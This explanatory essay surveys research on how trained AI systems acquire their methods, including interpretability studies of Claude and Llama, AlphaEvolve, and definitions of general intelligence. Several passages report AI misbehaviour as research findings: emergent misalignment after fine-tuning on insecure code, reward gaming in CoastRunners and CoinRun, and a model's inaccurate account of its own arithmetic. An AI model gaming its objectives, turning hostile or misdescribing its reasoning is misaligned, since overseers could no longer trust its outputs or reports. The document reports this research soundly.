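The team then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace of this longer conversation showed the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. So a chatbot's account of its own method is poor evidence of that method, for either side of the argument.

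The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside plain sums. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. Nobody had told the model to find the year by addition, but when the team replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

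Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favourable conclusion about four other language models. Most of their detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They took prompts it answered correctly, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17. The components that mattered most accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. In the later layers, about 200 units (1.5%) per layer were enough.

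Many of these units acted as rules of thumb. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to whether a number was even, or to its approximate size. No single rule is enough to answer 226 − 68, but many of them raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule.

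To test this, the researchers switched off all the units for one rule. Accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. When they switched off the rules that applied to a particular problem, performance collapsed. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected mistakes to come from problems covered by too few rules. The model made these mistakes because the rules gave the correct answer too little support.

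Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. They acknowledge that people defined the types of rule and may have imposed their own categories. All four models can read a number with several digits as a single unit, which makes the school method of working digit by digit harder to learn.

The two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Claude's two paths also consist of approximations and memorised entries, though the ones that Lindsey and colleagues traced fit together more neatly. Neither team found the carrying procedure that schools teach and the training text describes many times.

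### Words that a model has not yet written

Language models are often described as producing the words most likely to follow, as Edesess said of Bing. This describes the training objective accurately, but one could wrongly infer that the model considers only one word at a time. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to work that way when they studied how it writes rhyming couplets. They thought it would improvise until the end of the line and then pick a word that rhymed.

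In one example, the first line ended with "grab it" and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Activity for "rabbit" and "habit" was present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". Suppressing it at other positions had no effect. In 25 other poems, the team inserted activity for a chosen word at the line break. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, usually after writing a line in which the word made sense.

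The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they cannot tell whether the model improvised the others or their tools missed the plan. The planning they found is also not quite the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues described, because they did not show the model scoring candidate words against an objective. But it does show that training a model to predict the next word can produce a method that prepares for words further ahead.

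In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activations at one layer affects the chance that the model will produce a given word, at that point or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to use a word from effects specific to one text.

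When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick a sport without naming it yet, the lens showed "soccer", and the model later answered soccer. When they replaced the activity for soccer with that for rugby, it answered rugby. This is not very surprising, since they had selected the activity by its effect on words. A comparison across 14 categories is more informative. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens could express in words, which made up only 6 to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the part in words moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder at equal strength.

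The lens can also show the steps of a calculation that never appears in the output. The team told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. As the model copied, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of representations to the global workspace, which one theory describes as a shared hub that makes information in the human brain available for reasoning and speech. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed that theory, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The comparison is less exact than the measurements, and the team notes that transformers lack several features the theory attributes to the brain. The team takes no position on whether models experience anything.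 The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary stores as a single unit.

In a training experiment from the same work, the designers predicted an indirect effect of training because they had first learned something about the mechanism. They expected that if a model reasons through words it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves in uninterrupted conversations. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations improved, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new activity from the network largely undid the improvement.

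### Learning a task from the prompt

A language model can continue a pattern from a few worked examples in a prompt, even though its parameters do not change. One explanation is that training has produced a second learning procedure inside the network, which runs while the model is in use.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that this inner procedure can be gradient descent. In the one-parameter model y = wx, for instance, the first step of gradient descent on the example x = 2, y = 6 moved w from 0 to 1.2. The model would then predict 6 for a new input of 5.

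There is another way to get that 6 without storing w anywhere. Multiply the new input by the example's input (5 × 2 = 10), use the result to weight the example's answer (10 × 6 = 60), and multiply by a constant, 0.1. With several examples, do this for each and add the results:

prediction = 0.1 × (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) × new x

An attention layer can do this, at least in a simplified form, because it compares the current position with earlier ones and combines their contents according to how well they match. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set a layer's parameters to carry out this step. They then trained small transformers with simplified attention on problems of this kind and found that training produced nearly the same solution.

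In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues disputed that this explains real language models. They argued that those models learn from ordinary text, not from sets of regression problems, and that parameters set by hand show only what is possible. They also noted that the sum in the formula is the same whatever the order of the examples, but language models often change their answers when someone rearranges them.

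It would be wrong to treat small transformers as evidence of what a commercial chatbot does with a prompt.

 The result for small transformers still matters to the question of origins, because in them people wrote one optimisation procedure and training produced another.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Modular addition has a known correct method, so researchers could check whether the network had found it. They have tried the same check on networks trained on records of a game or of planetary motion, where the rules are also known.

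In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves, and they could use probes to recover the state of the board from its activations. When they altered the activations as though one disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network was using the board information to make its predictions.

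Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubted that such networks have learned the game's structure in a form they can use for other tasks. They gave a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and studied how it filled in the rest, without measuring or changing its activations. A network that had learned to represent a game as a sequence of boards should treat two lists of moves alike if they lead to the same board.

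The Othello networks did poorly on this test, although about 90% of their top predictions were legal moves. When the team trained one to draw the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. This makes sense because the original training had rewarded only legal moves. Both findings can be true, since the network uses information about the board to predict moves but keeps mainly what that task requires. Nikankin and colleagues also cite other researchers' analysis of an Othello network that predicted legal moves through many separate heuristics.

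In the more striking orbit study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). The simulations all used Newton's law of gravity, so the team asked whether the network had learned the law.

The researchers trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described those predictions. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were nonsense, and three did not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions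 of a comparison model that had received the masses and positions directly.

This shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the simple law behind the data. Why the network missed the law is less clear. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had presented positions. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated label, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, which left it little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

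Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When a network was given the previous 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, as if it were fitting a curve like Johannes Kepler, who described orbits before Newton explained them. When a network was given only the last two positions, its activations instead encoded the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. The network with the longer history predicted better.

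The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Their knowledge of physics therefore helped to determine what the network learned, which gives some support to the sceptic, although they didn't write the force law into the network. They also relied on linear probes, which show that the forces could be read from the network but not that the network used them.

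### Narrow training with broad effects

In all these studies, the learned method at least served the task people had set. But fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can also change behaviour far outside the task.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with security holes, with no warning about them. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did so about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

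In a control experiment, the team used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause hostility, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code fits a broader pattern of malice. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" would reduce the loss on those examples, so the data allowed the broader behaviour without requiring it.

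Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in much smaller models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, among other things. The effect varies greatly between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions for the training examples and the unrelated questions. This suggests that the narrow examples act on tendencies the model already had from earlier training.

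This finding is consistent with the Los Angeles Times op-ed's view that outputs reflect design choices and training data, since Betley's team chose every example. The op-ed's claim that AI does not discover behaviours on its own is harder to defend if it is read in a way that would have helped someone predict the result.

The rotations in Nanda's network are compact and work for every pair of numbers, while the arithmetic in Llama 3 is a patchwork that sometimes fails. But both methods developed during training. No engineer wrote the trigonometry in Nanda's network or Llama 3's rule for subtractions that come to between 150 and 180, so even the less impressive discoveries do not support the idea that designers program the behaviour.

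## Case reports: learning systems set to optimisation problems

Some systems fit the phrase "machine learning applied to optimisation" exactly. Their developers want to win a game, shorten a calculation or lay out a chip with less wire, so they write a program that scores success and use learning to raise the score. These systems are clearly narrow, which makes them a good test of whether a narrow system's behaviour has to be written by people. In several cases the best human answer was already public, so readers can check whether the system found something people didn't know.

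### Backgammon and Go

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated the likely result from any position, and the program played the legal move with the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the earlier estimates towards the latest one, much as Samuel's draughts program had done. At the end of a game, it shifted them towards the actual result.

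In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the network the positions of the pieces and no advice on strategy. It played at random at first, so some games lasted thousands of moves. After 200,000 games it played about as well as his earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed board features. Tesauro then added those features to TD-Gammon, and it became much stronger. He also supplied the rule for doubling the stakes, based on a 1970s formula. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

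TD-Gammon played some opening rolls differently from the experts. For 30 years, experts had almost always "slotted" with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, which means leaving a piece exposed on a valuable point in the hope of securing that point next turn. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces. Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in 1992. It was somewhat circular, because TD-Gammon had produced it by playing out both options many times. But a few leading players then tried the split in tournaments and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

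TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, made technical mistakes in endgames, where people could calculate the better move, and it could play no other game. Tesauro thought his method might struggle with Go and chess, partly because they have no dice to produce a variety of positions.

AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. According to Google DeepMind, its developers first showed it thousands of expert games, then had it play against different versions of itself. One of its networks suggested moves and another predicted the winner, and a search program used both to look ahead.

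AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, explains on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. The search used that probability to help decide which moves to examine first. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must therefore have had a very high estimated value to overcome that low probability. The value came from the network that predicted the winner and from quick simulated games.

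AlphaGo first learned from human games, so Fan Hui exaggerates when he also writes that human tradition does not burden its decisions. But a program that only imitated those games would almost never have played move 37, and none of AlphaGo's developers played Go well enough to write a rule that would have selected it.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Anyone can check a method of multiplying matrices, unlike the merit of a backgammon opening, which experts can argue about. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run neural networks. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The ordinary method computes the top left entry of the answer as ae + bg. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, which makes eight in total.

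In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2x2 matrices with seven multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his products. The table applies them to a first matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a second with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Product | Formula | Value |
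|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a(f − h) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| p₂ | (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p₃ | (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p₄ | (b − d)(g + h) | −2 × 15 = −30 |
| p₅ | (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p₆ | d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p₇ | (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Additions and subtractions then give the answer:

top left = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆ = 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19

top right = p₁ + p₂ = −2 + 24 = 22

bottom left = p₃ + p₆ = 35 + 8 = 43

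bottom right = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃ = 65 + 22 − 2 − 35 = 50

Strassen's method gives the same four numbers as the ordinary method because the unwanted terms cancel. For the top right entry, p₁ is af − ah and p₂ is ah + bh, so their sum is af + bh, as in the ordinary method.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is not worth using on single numbers. But Strassen's formulas never change the order of the factors in a product, so the letters can also stand for matrices. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications instead of 64. Multiplying large blocks takes much more work than adding them, so the method then saves work overall. Applying it repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

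A 4 by 4 method with 48 multiplications would reduce the 282 million to 255 million. People looked for one for decades. They found methods with fewer than 49, but those could not be applied to blocks and so did not help with larger matrices.

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a game for one player. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes the problem. Each move subtracts a pattern that a single multiplication can produce, and the aim is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. People supplied the table, the legal moves and a penalty for every move, and AlphaTensor learned to play through reinforcement learning. It found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1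 is 0, because it relies on cancellations that don't happen in ordinary arithmetic.

AlphaTensor also broke the record for multiplying 5 by 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, using 96 multiplications. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer published a method with 95.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, uses large language models to write and revise programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score. In each round, the system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt along with other attempts and their scores. A language model suggests changes to the code, and the system applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its score.

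Programs with high scores are more likely to be used as starting points for later attempts, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The language models' parameters stay fixed throughout, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) emphasises, so the models aren't trained on the particular problem.

For matrix multiplication, the program being revised was itself an optimiser that used gradient descent to look for sets of products that give the right answer. There were therefore three layers of optimisation: the training that produced the language models, the selection among programs, and the gradient descent those programs ran. The evaluator rewarded programs that reached a low number of multiplications and did so often. It rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half, so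 that an approximately correct method could not succeed.

Novikov and colleagues publish one series of 15 changes. The language models added random noise to help the search explore, penalties for numbers far from a multiple of one half, and limits on large values that loosened and tightened in cycles. The search found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, which include multiples of the square root of −1, with 48 multiplications. The method also works for ordinary numbers, which are a special case of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

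People supplied the problem, the evaluator and a first version of the search, which already used complex numbers. The language models had also learned from text that people wrote. Noise and penalties are textbook techniques, but no textbook contained this combination, and nobody had told the system which 48 products to use. Both the language model and the selection mattered. The results were worse when the team used only a small language model, and also when it kept asking for changes to the original program instead of building on earlier successes.

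### Corrections and later records

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find a 48-multiplication algorithm for complex matrices. That may be wrong, since Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had already announced a similar result. Dumas and colleagues also improved AlphaEvolve's algorithm by changing coordinates, so that it uses fractions instead of complex numbers and still needs only 48 multiplications.

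The new method also needs many additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. The first version without complex numbers used 315 of these for a 4 by 4 problem. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut this to 204 in October. But if every operation counts equally, that version beats a standard form of Strassen's method only once matrices reach about a million rows. Although they have other variants that narrow the gap, so far the record probably matters more in mathematics than in practical computing.

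A second record, broken in August 2026, concerns the exponent ω, the lowest power for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps when n is very large. Its exact value is unknown. The ordinary method gives an upper limit of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best proven upper limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

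Their paper is unusually clear about who did what. The proof turns any solution of a certain optimisation problem into a limit on ω. The researchers first reformulated that problem so that gradient descent could handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. This improved the limit by 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then revised their optimiser, which raised the total improvement to 0.000162, so people were responsible for about 60% of it.

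The approach also works outside Google. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* applied an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve to the old problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without forming a forbidden pattern.

### Savings at Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computing, where its most readable result is a formula for assigning jobs to machines. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor capacity cannot accept another job, so its memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve revised the rule that ranks the machines able to take a job. If the job would use a fraction x of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction y of its free memory, the new rule is:

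score = −(x + y + y/x + x/y)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. If a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. On a machine with the same free processor capacity but five times as much free memory, the job would take a tenth of the free memory, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5), or −5.8. The first machine scores higher because the job would use up its free processor capacity and free memory at the same rate.

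Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Before putting it into use, they tested it on recent workloads that had not been used to develop it. They preferred it to a rule from deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and fix it. So people can understand a rule that a system discovered, even if nobody intended it.

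Another revision sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average, and reduced their total training time by 1%. A third simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though other design software independently found the same simplification. Google DeepMind (2026) added in May that AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. These are all Google's own measurements.

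The loop can be applied to databases, circuits and pure mathematics, but each new problem needs a new evaluator. The programs it produces are specialised, so the rule for assigning jobs is useless for multiplying matrices.

### The dispute over chip placement

Google's earlier claim about designing chips has fared less well. Before software can fit millions of small components onto a chip, someone has to place the large blocks, such as memories. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a network that places these blocks one at a time. When it finishes, a program estimates the length of the wires and how crowded the layout is, and the network gets a higher reward for shorter wires and less crowding. In 2021 the researchers claimed in *Nature* that within six hours their method produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts.

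Critics mostly dispute whether the method beats older ones, especially simulated annealing. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, but less often as it runs. It involves no learning, and some mathematical optimisation falls outside the European Union's legal definition of AI. Google's 2020 preprint had compared the network with simulated annealing. In 2022, other Google researchers argued in an internal paper that this comparison had been too weak, but the company declined to publish the paper.

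Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego then rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released. They reported in 2023 that simulated annealing and commercial software usually did better than Google's method. For the annealing, they ran 320 copies of the program in parallel for 12.5 hours. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) strengthens the annealing with more ways to change a layout and more sensible starting layouts.

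Google's researchers replied in 2024, in *That Chip Has Sailed*, that the San Diego team had not tested their method properly because it had not first trained the network on other chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. The first objection is serious, because the point of the *Nature* paper was that the network improves with experience of earlier chips. But Google's best evidence comes from its own unpublished designs, which outsiders cannot test. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the method produces usable layouts than that it beats simulated annealing.

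Neither outcome would support the claim that designers specify behaviour, since simulated annealing also produces layouts that nobody drew. Search methods produced answers their programmers had not thought of long before anyone combined them with learning.

### Simple rules that beat neural networks

Neural networks for standard optimisation problems have prompted similar disputes. One such problem is the maximum independent set problem, in which the task is to find the largest group of points such that no two are joined by a line. It arises, for example, in scheduling as many jobs as possible without a clash. A simple "greedy" method picks the point with the fewest lines, removes it and its neighbours, and repeats.

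In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2022), Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi showed that a greedy method of this kind found larger groups than a much-publicised neural network, and took very little time. In their 2023 reply, the network's developers argued that the test was not representative because greedy methods do well when there are few lines. They reported that their network typically came within about 1% of the best results from a leading search method, and said they had never claimed to beat every alternative. This reasonably defends the network as a research project but gives little reason to use it.

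Other comparisons have had similar results. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (2024) describes a study of a popular system that combined a neural network with a search. The study found that the good results came from the classical search components and that the network made no meaningful contribution. The paper also reports that a classical algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, consistently finds nearly perfect routes through millions of cities, while learned methods do worse.

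*Unrealized Expectations* (2025) tested newer neural methods on the maximum independent set problem. Even on random graphs like those in their training data, the methods consistently performed worse than the best classical program, which ran on a single ordinary processor. Some often failed to beat the simplest greedy rule.

People overstate how well machine learning handles these problems when they call AI "only machine learning applied to optimisation", even though they mean to belittle it. AlphaEvolve avoids part of the difficulty by using learning to write a conventional program, which can include whatever classical methods work best.

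### High scores for the wrong thing

An optimiser can also score well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

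The boat did exactly what the score rewarded, which is consistent with the claim that programs only follow instructions. But the researchers neither intended nor foresaw this behaviour, and they learned from it that their score did not measure what they wanted.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned the wrong goal from a correctly specified reward. In the game CoinRun, the program controls a character that runs and jumps past obstacles, and it receives a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

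In every training level, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, as with the green exits in Hubinger's imagined mazes. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer, but someone had to notice the problem before they could apply this easy fix.

An experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) showed AlphaEvolve's strength and its dependence on the evaluator. The researchers asked it for a construction that would work for every whole number n, but the evaluator scored only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best possible construction for every perfect square. Some of its programs did so without identifying the principle that made them work, and one of these was optimal for only some of the other values of n.

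The request in the prompt covered more than the score measured, and the search optimised the score. A narrow system can find answers that its designers did not know, as TD-Gammon and AlphaEvolve did, so its narrowness does not imply that someone explicitly programmed its behaviour. But whoever writes the evaluator decides what counts as an answer, and can accidentally leave out most of the problem.

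## Tests of breadth across many tasks

TD-Gammon and AlphaTensor were narrow because their developers gave each system one kind of problem. Large language models are harder to classify because people use the same set of parameters for tax questions, poems and broken code. Researchers measure a model's breadth by giving it many different tasks. They can use the results to judge whether today's systems are narrow, but can learn little from them about where an ability came from, because a system could get the same score whether someone wrote its rules or training produced them.

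Anyone who calls a system narrow also needs some idea of what a general one would be like, and researchers disagree about that.

### Four definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. The score of an agent π is:

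Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

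Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no algorithm can find the shortest program for all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights are also disputable. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. A world with a tax office probably takes a very long program to simulate, so it would get little weight, and skill at tax advice would hardly affect the score.

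François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first as far more intelligent.

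In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that classifies AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman" systems beat 90%, 99% and all skilled adults. The grid listed ChatGPT as a whole under "emerging" general AI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the grid placed current systems at "competent" narrow AI, which is right only for what language models did best in 2023, such as short essays and simple code.

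The fourth definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on how people do in mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

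| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

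These scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover this year's models. It is hard to call GPT-5 narrow in the way MYCIN was, because it earned some credit in nine of the ten areas. But it scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means it could not retain what it learned from one day's work to the next.

The total hides weaknesses because it is the sum of the ten scores, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores even though they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If they multiplied the scores instead, both models would get zero, because each scores zero in at least one area. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also admit that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are specific to English.

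| Definition | What earns a high score | How a champion Go program would do |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments, especially simple ones | Badly, since Go is one environment among infinitely many |
| Chollet | Learning new tasks from little practice | Badly, since it needed a vast number of practice games |
| Morris and colleagues | Beating a large share of skilled adults at many tasks | "Superhuman", but narrow |
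| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Close to zero |

The four definitions lead to the same conclusion about the Go program but not about a language model. A model trained on a large part of the internet has had far more practice than any person, which counts against it on Chollet's definition but doesn't affect its score on the other three.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

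Yann LeCun, then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the concept of general intelligence in a December 2025 podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Fast Company (2025) quotes him explaining that we don't notice this specialisation because we can only apprehend the problems we can think of. He added that there were "lots of mathematical arguments for this".

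LeCun and three co-authors later published one such argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as meaning that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem for search algorithms in 1997, and its exact conditions matter to the argument.

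Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A function f gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm tries m different candidates, one at a time, and may use the scores it has already seen to choose the next. Call the resulting list of scores d. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, then, every algorithm does equally well on average, by any measure that depends only on the scores it finds.

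With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. An algorithm looking for a 1 finds it on the first try in four of the eight, whichever candidate it tries. By the second try it has succeeded in six, and by the third in seven. Choosing the next candidate cleverly can't improve on this, because the scores already seen give no information about the others.

In real problems, by contrast, the scores already seen usually carry information about the rest. If a chip designer moves a block slightly, the length of the wires usually changes slightly. Nearly all possible functions lack such a pattern. With 1,000 candidates and scores of 0 or 1, fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the complete list of scores. An algorithm can therefore beat random search on every problem people care about, with those gains offset by losses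 on patternless problems that nobody will ever pose.

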